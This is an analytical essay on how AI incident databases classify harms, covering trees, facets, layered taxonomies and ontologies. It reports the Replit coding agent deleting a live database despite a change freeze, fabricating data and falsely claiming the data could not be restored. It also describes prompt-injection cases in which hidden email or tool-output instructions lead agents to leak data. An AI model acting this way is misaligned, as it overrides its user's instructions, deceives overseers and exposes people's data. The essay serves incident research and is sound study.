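Jiao and colleagues explain how they classified three incidents that could each have fit another category. Students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude images of female classmates. The researchers classified the harm to the girls under representation and dignity because it lay in how others saw them. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, and they classified his death under physical harm. At a school near Baltimore, police handcuffed a student after a weapons detector mistook his bag of crisps for a gun. They classified that case under autonomy because the student temporarily lost his liberty but was not injured.

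The reasons are sensible, but the scheme's total of 409 psychological harm incidents includes none of the three. A psychologist studying distress in children would want to read about all three, and would have to know to look in other branches.

Abercrombie and colleagues avoid forcing a choice between harms by letting an incident have as many as apply. Their categories still form a tree, but an incident can appear in several places in it, so the category counts can add up to more than the number of incidents. Suppose 40 incidents involve physical harm, 50 involve psychological harm and 15 of these involve both. The database then holds 75 such incidents, not 90. Software can easily count each incident once, but a reader who adds up the published totals will overcount.

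As a compromise, Jiao and colleagues label each incident with one harm to an individual and one harm to society, so the Almendralejo case also counts as toxic content in circulation. This avoids a choice between the two kinds of harm, but the labels still leave out the psychological harm to the girls.

Their lower level also breaks the rules of a tree in two small ways. Exposure to toxic content appears under both representation (17 incidents) and psychological harm (62), so a total must include both. Under psychological harm, "emotional distress" has 36 incidents while its sibling "anxiety / distress" has none. The definition of emotional distress includes anxiety, so the zero probably reflects overlapping categories rather than a lack of incidents involving anxious children. Across the scheme, 38 subtypes have no incidents.

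### What the first split hides

The order in which a taxonomy's designer divides risks determines what its users can find easily. According to *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026), IBM's AI risk atlas first divides risks by where they originate, such as training data or a system's output. An engineer responsible for training data can find the relevant risks in one branch. Someone concerned with reputational damage may have to search every branch, whereas the taxonomy of Abercrombie and colleagues has a branch for it.

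Adding levels does not solve the problem, because risks that match on the last attribute are scattered across branches. The policy taxonomy has 60 discrimination risks, formed by combining three discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics such as race, age and disability. Grouping them by activity first puts the three disability risks in three different places, while grouping them by characteristic first spreads the risks for each activity across 20.

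Health is even more scattered. It appears as a type of sensitive data under privacy, as a protected characteristic under discrimination, and as medical advice under operational misuse.

Privacy has 72 risks formed in the same way, by combining activities with types of data. Together, the privacy and discrimination combinations make up 132 of the 314 lowest-level risks, or 42%. The discrimination risks could have been written as two short lists with 23 entries in total, but as it is, each new protected characteristic adds three entries to the tree.

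The MIT team faced a larger version of this problem. Some of the frameworks it had collected described how or why risks arise, with categories such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake", and others described particular hazards, such as "Noisy Training Data". Neither kind could be nested under the other without repetition, because a hazard can have several causes and a cause can lead to many hazards. The team therefore made two taxonomies, the domain taxonomy and a causal taxonomy that records who or what caused a risk, whether on purpose, and when.

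The separation is incomplete, because the domain tree still contains causes. "Malicious actors" is a domain defined by intent. False information belongs under "Misinformation" if an AI system produces it by accident, and under "Malicious actors" if someone spreads it deliberately. To classify a false news story, a labeller therefore has to know its author's purpose, which news coverage of the incident may not reveal.

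### Security attacks and multi-agent risks

Slattery and colleagues criticise earlier classifications for overlapping categories, but acknowledge that their own domains overlap too. When a risk fits several domains, they choose the most relevant one. This rule can affect the totals, as two subdomains show.

Subdomain 2.2 covers weaknesses in AI systems that attackers can exploit to gain access, steal data or make a system behave unsafely. Subdomain 7.6 covers risks from AI agents interacting with one another, and its definition includes "new security vulnerabilities". Suppose a company has one agent that reads incoming emails and another that can open the customer database. An attacker sends an email with a hidden instruction, the first agent passes it on as a normal request, and the second sends out the customers' records. This incident fits 2.2 because it is an attack on an AI system, and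 7.6 because it works only when the second agent acts on the first agent's request.

The leak of customer data also fits subdomain 2.1, on privacy. The choice between 2.1 and 2.2 affects only the subdomain totals, because both belong to the domain "Privacy & Security". Choosing subdomain 7.6 also changes the domain totals, because it belongs to "AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations".

Suppose a database has 100 incidents of these kinds, of which 60 are purely security attacks, 25 are purely multi-agent failures and 15 are both. A labeller who favours 2.2 will report 75 security incidents and 25 multi-agent ones, while a labeller who favours 7.6 will report 60 and 40. If the second replaces the first, multi-agent incidents will seem to have risen by 60% solely because the labeller changed.

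The team could adopt a tie-break, such as filing an incident under 7.6 whenever the harm required more than one agent. That would make the counts consistent, but a security team that opened only 2.2 would miss 15 of the 75 attacks, and that share would grow as companies connected more agents.

### What a fixed place is good for

Defenders of hierarchies can accept these points and still prefer them, because calculating totals requires a rule that puts each item in one place, and an imperfect rule may be better than none. Slattery and colleagues could report that AI welfare makes up less than 1% of the risks in their database, and technical safety and failures 26%, because each risk had one domain. They present the repository as a common starting point and do not expect it to suit every purpose. They also recommend it for introducing people to the field. Seven domains are more useful to newcomers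 than a search box, because newcomers do not yet know what to search for.

Jiao and colleagues relied on the same rule for their main result. They assigned each of 1,331 incidents one primary failure, which fell into one of four groups. The primary failure lay in how people or organisations deployed the system in 779 incidents, and in the model in 196. They therefore argue that testing models is not enough to protect children.

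Such a result depends on which failure the researchers treat as primary. In the Baltimore case, they chose the detector's mistake, which counts as a model failure, and treated the lack of a human check before armed police arrived as a contributing factor. Someone who thought the missing check mattered more would have put the case in the larger group. If many cases are as debatable as this one, the gap between the groups could be wider or narrower than reported.

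Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem whether incident categories can avoid overlaps and gaps without becoming too coarse to be informative. Even broad categories can overlap, as the MIT tree's seven domains do on disinformation. This matters little for teaching, because a student can learn that disinformation relates to both misinformation and malicious actors, but it matters much more to a ministry comparing the totals for those two domains.

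A category's number also has to stay the same across versions of a taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues assign 4.2 to cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 to fraud, while the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website reverses these numbers. An entry of "4.2" in a spreadsheet could therefore mean either category unless the spreadsheet also records which version its author used.

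## Faceted classification

Librarians had to classify items that fit two categories long before anyone classified AI failures. S. R. Ranganathan, who became a librarian in Madras in the 1920s, was unhappy with the Dewey Decimal Classification because a book on the anatomy of flowering plants could go under either plant anatomy or flowering plants. Whichever the librarian chose, readers who looked under the other would miss the book.

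According to Satija's *Colon Classification (CC)*, Ranganathan got the idea of building categories from parts in 1924 at Selfridge's, a London department store, where a salesman was making one toy after another from the same Meccano set. A librarian could list kinds of plant in one place and the aspects from which people study plants in another, then use a colon to join "flowering plants" to "anatomy". Ranganathan published the system as the Colon Classification in 1933.

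He later called each of these lists a facet. As Hudon notes in *Facet*, Otto Kaiser had used a similar idea at the end of the nineteenth century, when he built an index from things, processes and countries. Hudon also collects decades of conflicting definitions of a facet, from the name of a database field to a basic category of all knowledge. One of the clearest defines it as the full set of subclasses that result from dividing a class by a single characteristic. For example, dividing people by age gives children, adolescents and adults. The values within a facet have to meet the same conditions as siblings in a tree.

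A physical book still needs one place on a shelf, so the Colon Classification combines its facets in a fixed order. If the kind of plant comes first, books on anatomy end up scattered among the plants, as they would in a hierarchical classification. Satija points out that only shelves require one place per item, and that listing an item in several places is helpful in a database. A reader can start from anatomy or from flowering plants and reach the same book. Software also hides the notation, which had grown to 74 symbols by the seventh edition and made Ranganathan's system unpopular.

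### Nine labels, 27 combinations

Slattery and colleagues built a causal taxonomy alongside their tree of domains. It is a small faceted classification, with three facets of three values each. The percentages are shares of the risks in the MIT repository.

| Facet | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 39%, AI 41%, other 20% |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal | Intentional 34%, unintentional 35%, other 31% |
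| Timing | When the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

If a scheme has *k* facets, and their lists hold *n*₁, *n*₂, … *n*ₖ values, then

labels to define = *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ

combinations available = *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

The causal taxonomy has three facets with three labels each, so its 9 labels give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Treating the 24 subdomains as a fourth facet gives 33 labels and 27 × 24 = 648 combinations. A single tree that drew the same distinctions would need 648 categories at its lowest level, such as "fraud, by a human, intentional, after deployment".

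Revising the taxonomy widens the gap between the two versions. A fourth timing value for harm during testing, which would suit the break-in at Hugging Face, would add one label to the MIT team's faceted version but 216 categories to the tree, one for each combination of entity, intent and subdomain (3 × 3 × 24).

A tree's designer could avoid drawing all 648 branches by listing only the combinations that occur, but someone would then have to notice each new combination and add a branch for it. With facets, a labeller can describe a new combination as soon as it appears.

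Users can also apply the filters in any order, so they don't have to guess which division the designer thought more important. Someone studying toxic content can select the domain "Discrimination & Toxicity" and then use timing to separate the risk of training a model on toxic material from the risk of showing it to users. Someone auditing training data can start from everything that happens before deployment and find the same risks.

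A drawback of faceted classification is that totals for single facets provide little information about combinations. AI causes 41% of the repository's risks and 35% are unintentional, but the share that are both could be anything from zero to 35%. Finding the actual share requires counting the risks that meet both criteria.

### What kind of harm, and did it happen?

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) uses the same approach to describe harm. The framework comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose annotators had spent a year labelling about 100 AIID incidents. It requires four elements for an AI harm: a person or thing that suffers, a harm or potential harm, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm.

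Two further facets record whether the harm is tangible and whether it happened or only could have. An outsider could observe and verify a tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income. Discrimination and invasion of privacy are intangible.

Hoffmann and Frase illustrate the second question with a self-driving car that fails to recognise a red light. If the car hits a pedestrian, the case is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way at the last second, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly injure someone later. All three cases involve physical harm, actual or potential, so a safety engineer can search for them together, while a statistician can use the answer to the second question to count only the injuries. That field would also let a researcher remove AIID's near misses before comparing its incidents with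 the OECD's, if labellers had filled it in for every record.

One incident can involve several harms, so its record can include both tangible and intangible ones. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the families' debts were a tangible harm and the discrimination against immigrant families was an intangible one.

When CSET adapted the framework for AIID, it also recorded:

- who developed and who deployed the system, and in which sector
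- what data the system took in and what task it performed
- how many people were injured, or on what basis the system treated people differently
- whether a child was involved, whether several AI systems were interacting, and whether someone had designed the system to do harm
- how much autonomy the system had: whether a person had to approve its actions, could step in while it acted, or had no part in them

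The adapted version is less purely faceted than the framework. Whether harm is tangible or intangible determines which questions come next, like the first split in a small tree. CSET kept events, near misses and issues apart for tangible harm but stopped distinguishing them for intangible harm, because the news reports rarely had enough detail and the line was harder to draw. Tangible harm must also affect someone potentially identifiable, while for intangible harm it is enough to describe a group, such as people with names that advertisers' software associates with Black Americans.

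Hoffmann and Frase expect other organisations to change the categories, and they even leave the definition of AI open. CSET's own definition excludes rule-based and statistical formulas, so it leaves out a decades-old equation for estimating kidney function, even though the equation understated the risk to Black patients and plainly did harm. Two organisations could fill in the same fields and still produce different totals because they defined AI differently.

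### Known and potential causes

An editor can usually learn from a newspaper article what an AI system was for, sometimes how it worked, and seldom why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy around this difference in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. The taxonomy has separate sets of labels for the system's goal (such as translation), its methods and technologies (such as a neural network), and the technical causes of failure. A labeller marks each label "known" or "potential", links it to passages in the reports and explains the choice in a comment.

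The labeller works from the facts that are easiest to establish towards the hardest:

1. Read the reports and label the system's goal.
2. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same goal.
3. Use their labels, the reports and expert knowledge to work out the likely methods.
4. Retrieve earlier incidents with the same methods, and use them in the same way to work out the likely causes.

Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate this with an incident in which Israeli police arrested a man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The system's goal was translation, and a search for that goal returns two other incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a Chinese app translated "black foreigner" as a racial slur. Together with what experts know about languages with little training text, these cases suggest limited training data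 and biased data as causes.

In the first 41 incidents, labellers applied an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 causes per incident. They marked 49% of the labels "known" and 51% "potential". Readers can exclude the "potential" labels, so their large share is no reason to discard the scheme. Without these marks, labellers would have to leave most causes blank or present guesses as facts.

The method makes some patterns hard to interpret. If labellers infer the cause of a new translation failure from the causes of old ones, translation failures will seem to share causes even if they don't. A researcher looking for links between goals and causes should therefore begin with the "known" labels.

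### How AI agents fail

The Agent Incident Registry applies facets to a narrower subject, AI agents. Kumar and colleagues use separate fields for facts that other databases tend to merge. The table shows the main fields and, for those with one value per record, the distribution of the 487 records.

| Question | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Who acted? | The agent (380), a person relying on its output (36), someone targeting the AI system (69), or nobody beyond a test that drew out a response (2) |
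| How did the event come to light? | An attack in the wild (110), a failure with no attacker (92), researchers disclosing a flaw (199), a research demonstration (86) |
| Did a real party suffer harm? | Yes (184), no (303) |
| How much autonomy did the agent exercise? | Assistant, copilot that needs approval, semi-autonomous, fully autonomous |
| What was the mechanism? | One or more of 12 kinds of system, such as browser agents; one of eight kinds of trigger; one or more codes from the OWASP list of agent risks |
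| Which controls were in place? | One or more of 11 kinds, or none or unknown |

Two cases from 2025 show why the separate fields are useful. A coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to make no changes. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Both are agent failures, and a paper on the Copilot flaw called it a "real-world" exploit, but only the Replit user is known to have lost anything. Kumar and colleagues classify the Replit event as realised harm with no attacker and the Copilot event as a demonstrated capability.

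The team looked for duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, vendors, dates and titles, and a curator reviewed every proposed match. An attack campaign gets one record however many downloads or victims it involves. A flaw and a later attack that exploits it get separate records only if the attack has its own source and raises its own question about realised harm. The team kept another 52 leads out of the registry because they could not retrieve a supporting source.

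Several fields allow more than one value, so a record can describe an attack that passes from one agent to another. A labeller can mark the system as both an office assistant and a multi-agent system, and a search for either finds it. As a result, the category counts add up to more than the number of records. The 451 records within the scope of the OWASP list carry 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Kumar and colleagues list the dominant code first for anyone who needs a single category per record.

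They also flag 113 records in which it is debatable who acted. Among the 380 records in which the agent acted, 33% involved realised harm. Excluding the flagged records lowers this to 32%, and reassigning them to shift the figure as far as possible in each direction gives a range from 27% to 42%. If each record had one label and no flag, readers would see only the 33%.

Shared facets let researchers compare incidents with safety tests. InjecAgent is a benchmark of 1,054 cases that test whether agents obey instructions an attacker has hidden in a tool's output. Kumar and colleagues described these cases with the registry's fields and found that the cases covered three of the 12 kinds of system and all involved an attacker. The registry has 92 failures without an attacker, 87 of which caused real harm. A developer who relied on this benchmark alone would not test for what happened on Replit.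 The comparison shows which kinds of failure the tests omit, but not how common those failures are.

### The same design in computer security and medicine

Security teams have used facets for years. The Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing (VERIS) describes an incident by who caused it (actor), what they did (action), what they affected (asset), and whether the damage was to confidentiality, integrity or availability (attribute). According to the Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* (2024), an incident can have several values for each facet. If an outside attacker uses a fake email to trick an employee into installing malware, the labeller records both the deception and the malware as actions.

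The telecoms company Verizon uses VERIS for its annual report on data breaches. When it published *Incident classification patterns and subsets*, it could record more than 2,400 values for each incident. Few readers want that much detail, so in 2014 its analysts grouped similar incidents into nine patterns, such as cyber-espionage and lost or stolen assets. The patterns covered 94% of all the incidents Verizon had collected but only 85% of the newest year's, and "Everything Else" had become one of the largest patterns. *Incident classification patterns* explains how Verizon then retired four patterns and used machine learning to form new ones. Because the facets already recorded the details, the analysts could regroup old incidents without rereading every case.

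This arrangement gives readers a short list that can change over time. Its weakness is that a pattern can keep its name while the incidents it covers change. Verizon warns that the "Miscellaneous Errors" pattern did not contain quite the same incidents in 2021 as in 2014.

Medicine starts from a tree instead. In the eleventh revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), a doctor or clerk picks a stem code and can attach extension codes for details such as the side of the body. Mabon, Steinum and Chute (2022), in *Postcoordination of codes in ICD-11*, give the example of a patient who trips over a rug at home and breaks a hip:

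NC72.30&XK9K&XJ5V7&XJ44E/PA60&XE3WK&XE266

NC72.30 is the stem code for this type of hip fracture. The next three codes add that the fracture is on the right, runs straight across the bone and has not broken the skin. After the slash, PA60 is the stem code for a fall, and the last two codes record that it involved a rug and happened at home. A health ministry can count hip fractures from the first code alone, while a researcher can search for falls involving rugs.

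Combining codes can create two ways to express the same thing, a problem that a plain tree does not have. ICD-11 has a single code for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, but a user can also combine the codes for unspecified retinopathy and type 2 diabetes. Unless software converts one version into the other, a count will miss some patients. Mabon and colleagues describe rules that catch many such duplicates, although in 2022 the rules missed this one.

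The MIT repository already resembles ICD-11. Its domains act as stems, and entity, intent and timing act as extensions. It also shares ICD-11's problem with duplicate meanings. Because intent also defines the domain "Malicious Actors", a labeller can record deliberate wrongdoing twice, or record it in one field and contradict it in the other.

### Empty combinations and missing facts

The 648 combinations would divide the existing incidents thinly. AIID had issued almost 1,700 incident numbers by September 2026. Even if each were a live record, the average would be 2.6 incidents per combination, and real incidents would not be spread evenly. The subdomain "competitive dynamics" accounts for 1% of the risks in the MIT repository. If it also accounted for 1% of 1,700 incidents, it would have 17, leaving at least ten of its 27 combinations empty.

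Some combinations are empty because they make no sense. Nine of the 27 combinations for fraud pair it with "unintentional", which is close to a contradiction. VERIS has 315 combinations of its main values (3 actors × 7 actions × 5 assets × 3 attributes), including a flood caused by a business partner.

Combinations with few or no incidents do little harm to searching, since software can hide values that would return nothing, but they make statistics less reliable. A rise from one incident to three the next year, for example, may be chance. Users can drop facets until the groups are large enough. Keeping only domain and entity in the MIT scheme gives 21 combinations (seven domains by three entities), with about 80 incidents each on average. Another user could keep timing instead of entity, whereas a tree would allow merging only along the branches its designer chose.

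Missing facts are a worse problem, because adding a field does not make them public. In *Why We Need to Know More*, Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared the fields of AIID, AIAAIC and a third database, *Where in the World is AI?* They found that the schemes concentrated on sector and location but captured little about the causes and effects of harm or the responses to it. They also warned that relying on easily observed information can make underlying causes harder to find.

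The Agent Incident Registry has fields for much of this, but many are unfilled. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources do not mention the controls on the agent. The field for the tools an agent had access to is "unknown" in all 487, although the lack of such facts elsewhere was one reason for building the registry. The trigger is "other" in 113 records. Kumar and colleagues leave the thinly covered fields out of their statistics.

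Better access to sources would only partly help. Verizon receives incident data from almost a hundred organisations, but its *DBIR 2026 executive summary* (2026) reports that specific details are often missing because of secrecy and the difficulty of responding to incidents.

A schema should at least record why a value is missing. In a field for an agent's controls, "none" means that the agent had no controls, "unknown" means that the source did not mention any, and "other" means that the agent had a control the list does not include. Merging "none" with "unknown" can make a journalist's failure to mention controls look like evidence of negligence. Kumar and colleagues instruct labellers to mark a value as unknown when the source does not mention it. In the MIT causal taxonomy, "other" under entity covers both ambiguous risks and risks that neither a human nor an AI system causes, so nobody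 can tell how much of the 20% coded "other" comes from vague source documents.

### When one facet hides another

Separate fields can make their values seem independent. Among the registry's 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents, which looks like strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous. The table divides these records by how the event came to light.

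| Autonomy | Records | With realised harm | Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker: harm realised | Disclosed flaws and demonstrations: harm realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Copilot that needs approval | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

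Autonomy is confounded with how events came to light. Nearly every assistant record comes from researchers who found or demonstrated a flaw, and such work seldom harms anyone. More than half of the fully autonomous records come from events outside the laboratory, most of which caused harm. Among events outside the laboratory, 86% of those involving assistants and 91% of those involving fully autonomous agents caused harm, but the seven assistant cases are far too few for the difference to mean much.

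One remedy is to calculate what each group's share would be if all four had the same mix of events:

adjusted share = sum over the four routes of (route's share of the whole registry) × (share with realised harm in that group and route)

Kumar and colleagues made this adjustment for all 487 records and got 42% for assistants, 41% for copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones, which removes most of the rise. They don't present the adjusted figures as estimates of risk either, because some groups contain only one or two records and the registry cannot show how many agents ran without trouble.

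The sources distort the results in a similar way. One security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

A tree with a branch for each level of autonomy would have produced the same misleading 8% and 54%. A separate field for how each event was discovered exposed the problem, so a designer who drops that field to shorten the form also removes the means of checking the other fields.

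## Several classification schemes on the same records

Trees and facets both organize a database around the questions its designer thought of. A third approach stores classifications separately from the incident records, so people can apply any number of taxonomies to the same records. Someone with a new question can then add a taxonomy without changing the records or anyone else's labels.

Since July 2021, AIID editors have filled in the core of each record, and outside groups have contributed the classification layers. *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) explains that the database does not offer one authoritative version of events because "reasonable parties" can have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. The AIID collects several news reports about an incident for the same reason.

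The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* now has three entries: CSET's harm taxonomy, the GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) taxonomy, and the MIT repository's domain and causal taxonomies. Each taxonomy's contributors remain responsible for it. Readers can filter incidents by a value from any of the taxonomies.

The core record still reflects some editorial judgement. In the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 101*, on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the editors blame a "discriminatory algorithm", and they list the Dutch tax authority as a harmed party alongside the families it accused. Both choices are defensible, but anyone who labels the incident starts from them.

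### What the AIID asks of a new scheme

If anyone could add a layer, readers would soon face dozens of overlapping ones. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025), dated 30 May, sets out seven principles for deciding which to accept. (RAIC is the Responsible AI Collaborative.) The main demands are:

- **Clear definitions.** They should be clear enough to settle disputes about how to classify an incident. The categories should be specific enough to apply to the AIID's data without becoming unwieldy.
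- **Upkeep.** The AIID prefers organisations that will clarify ambiguous categories and keep labelling new incidents. It also prefers schemes whose creators have already applied them to the existing ones.
- **A machine-readable form.** Software should be able to load the categories from a standard format such as JSON or XML.
- **Unique identifiers.** Each category needs its own, to prevent confusion.
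- **Mappability.** Ideally, users can match the categories to those of other major AI incident taxonomies.

A proposal also shouldn't largely duplicate an existing taxonomy, favour a political position or blame the parties to an incident. Its creators have to explain how they developed the categories and release the work under the AIID's licence.

Requiring definitions to settle disputes is compatible with McGregor's argument that reasonable people disagree, if the disagreement is between schemes. CSET and MIT may classify an incident differently because they want to know different things, but two people using CSET's scheme should classify it the same way.

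The policy covers new taxonomies, and some of the existing layers would do poorly under it. CSET says its annotators stopped work in June 2024. The MIT layer lacks the subdomain for multi-agent risks and swaps the numbers that MIT's website gives to fraud and cyberattacks. Golpayegani and colleagues note that MIT publishes its taxonomy as a spreadsheet, which they do not count as machine-readable. A stricter reading of the rule on blame might exclude the domain "Malicious Actors".

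### How much of the database each layer covers

In 2021, CSET applied the first edition of its taxonomy to every incident in the database. The later classifications are less complete. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of more than 750 incidents, 214 (about 29%) had labels from CSET's second edition and 188 (about 25%) had GMF labels.

Partial layers are especially hard to combine. Suppose a researcher wants to know which technical failures lie behind discrimination, using CSET for the harm and GMF for the cause. Only incidents with both sets of labels are of any use. With 750 incidents in total, the overlap could be anywhere from zero to 188. If each team had picked its incidents at random, the expected overlap would be

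214 × 188 / 750 ≈ 54 incidents

The real figure may be higher, since both teams may have started with the same older, well-known cases, but that would make the sample less typical of the whole database.

| Layer | Coverage in 2024 | Latest coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, second edition | 214 incidents | Nearly 300 annotated by June 2024, when work stopped |
| GMF | 188 incidents | No total published |
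| MIT domain and causal taxonomies | Not reported | 988 incidents (July 2026) |

The MIT figure is the sum of the values for any one of the three causal fields on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. Incident numbers had reached 1,627 by the end of July 2026, according to the database's *AI agent system developers* page. MIT's classifications therefore cover about three fifths of the incidents, and CSET's cover less than a fifth. Both shares are slightly too low because some incident numbers no longer have a live record.

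The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists only the five most common values in each field. The most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents) and face recognition (24), and the most common known technology is visual object detection (74). Chatbots account for 18 incidents. The labels therefore seem to come mostly from incidents that predate the spread of generative AI, and an engineer building a coding agent would learn little from them.

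The MIT layer is the largest because a language model labels the incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes running such a tool over the whole AIID. The separate MIT tracker classifies all AIID incidents under four schemes: the two MIT taxonomies, the EU AI Act's risk levels, and a severity scale for 13 categories of harm. These complete labels are on a different website from the AIID's own records.

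Machine labels can also change when the incident does not. In an older copy of incident 101, the entity that caused the harm was labelled "Other", and in a newer copy on the AI Incident Database it is labelled "AI". In March 2025, the database's *MIT* page counted 270 incidents under AI system safety, failures and limitations. By July 2026 it counted 261, although the layer as a whole had grown. New incidents cannot lower a count, so someone must have relabelled, merged or removed old ones. Researchers who cite these labels should give the date they read them.

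### Two incidents under five schemes

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a useful test because it is more complex than most incidents. The benefits system treated a second nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, mostly from low-income families, were falsely accused, and that ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected.

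The other case is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database in July 2025 while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the agent produced fake data and wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. This record has only the MIT layer.

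The table uses published labels where available. The CSET labels for the Dutch case come from two copies of its AI Incident Database record. The record lists GMF as a layer but does not display the GMF labels. Kumar and colleagues published the registry's labels for Replit. An asterisk marks labels the author assigned by applying each scheme's definitions to the public accounts.

| Scheme | Dutch childcare benefits scandal | Replit database deletion |
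|---|---|---|
| MIT domain taxonomy | 1.1, unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI; unintentional; after deployment | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| CSET | Financial and intangible harm; unequal treatment by nation of origin, citizenship or immigrant status; public administration; a person makes the final decision* | Tangible harm that occurred*; no unequal treatment*; information and communication*; no person overseeing each action* |
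| GMF | Goal: fraud detection (known)*. Causes: lack of transparency (known)*, distributional bias (potential)* | Goal: code generation (known)*. Causes: misinformation generation hazard (known)*, unsafe exposure or access (potential)* |
| Agent Incident Registry | Outside its scope* | Failure with no attacker; harm realised |

The MIT causal taxonomy gives both cases the same three labels, although one is a government's treatment of thousands of families over several years and the other is one company's lost data. The labels are useful for separating accidents from deliberate misuse across hundreds of incidents, but they don't distinguish one accident from another.

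The labels are also open to argument. The MIT definition attributes a risk to humans if it arises from human actions such as choosing poor training data or using a system improperly. Someone at the tax authority or its supplier presumably decided that nationality should count, so "Human" would be a fair label for the Dutch case. The AIID has used the other two possible values at different times, so all three are defensible for one of the best-documented incidents in the database.

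The domain taxonomy separates the cases easily, but it puts Replit in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness". That is a strange description of an agent that could carry out the deletion and had been told repeatedly not to make changes. Subdomain 7.1, for AI systems that act against the goals of their designers or users, would fit at least as well. A researcher looking for disobedient agents could miss Replit by searching only 7.1, and 7.3 is the largest subdomain, with 253 incidents to search.

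CSET's scheme is the best of the five at describing who was harmed in the Dutch case and why the system singled them out. It is less helpful with the Replit case. The autonomy field is hard to fill in because the user was giving the agent instructions but could not stop it in time, which falls somewhere between full autonomy and human supervision. The scheme also has no obvious place for the agent's false statement about restoring the data.

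GMF suits an engineer who wants to avoid repeating a technical mistake. In the Dutch case, the engineer could use it to label the model as opaque and the data as potentially skewed. But Amnesty blames a "disgraceful process" as well as the algorithm, and GMF has no label for how officials treated the families. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy concentrates on technical failures, while the AIID also accepts incidents in which the technology worked as intended but its use caused harm.

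Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) would leave out the Dutch case because it covers only AI agents, and a model that scores benefit claims for officials is not one. For the Replit case, though, it is the only one of the five schemes that records whether a safeguard existed and whether it held. Lemkin's freeze existed but did not hold, which is probably the most useful thing for another company to know.

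Adding classification layers cannot correct a mistake in the underlying facts. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, while the AIID describes a delayed recovery. A labeller using the same severity scale for both would score the event higher from the OECD record than from the AIID record.

### Stating who suffered what

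Adding layers gives a record more labels but does not connect them. Incident 101 lists two harmed parties, the tax authority and the families, and two kinds of harm, financial and intangible. The labels do not show which party suffered which harm, so a reader has to work it out from the description, which software counting thousands of records cannot do.

An ontology solves this by stating the relations as well as the categories. It defines kinds of things, such as systems, risks and people, and the ways in which they can be linked. Golpayegani and colleagues built one for the EU AI Act, called the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO). It has 56 kinds of things and 61 relations. Its risk half runs in a chain:

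1. An AI system has a risk, which arises from a risk source, such as a flaw in the system.
2. The risk has a consequence, the direct outcome.
3. The consequence has an impact on individuals, groups, society or the environment.
4. A risk control can address any link in the chain.

AIRO also distinguishes the AI user, who interacts with the system, from the AI subject, whom the system affects. Golpayegani and colleagues tested AIRO on two incidents from AIAAIC and an invented exam-monitoring tool. One incident concerns VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate the risk that a victim of gender violence will be attacked again. The police are the users and the victim is the subject. The risk is a score that is too low, the consequence is that the victim gets no police protection, and the impact is on her safety. The control is the officers' power to raise the score, but an outside audit found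 that in most cases they trusted the system despite warning signs.

The advantage over labels is clearest with two invented systems that both score loan applications. In each, a wrong score harms applicants and a data leak harms employees, and the only control is staff training. In system A the training teaches staff to catch wrong scores, and in system B it teaches them to prevent leaks. Both systems would have exactly the same labels:

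- risks: wrong score, data leak
- people affected: applicants, employees
- control: staff training

Suppose a regulator asks, "Which systems pose a risk to the people they assess that no control addresses?" The answer is system B, because it has no control that protects applicants from wrong scores. An ontology can return this answer by following the links from applicant to risk to control. With the labels alone, software would have to return both systems or neither. A database that gave each harm its own row, listing the victim and control, could provide some of this ability and would be simpler to build than an ontology.

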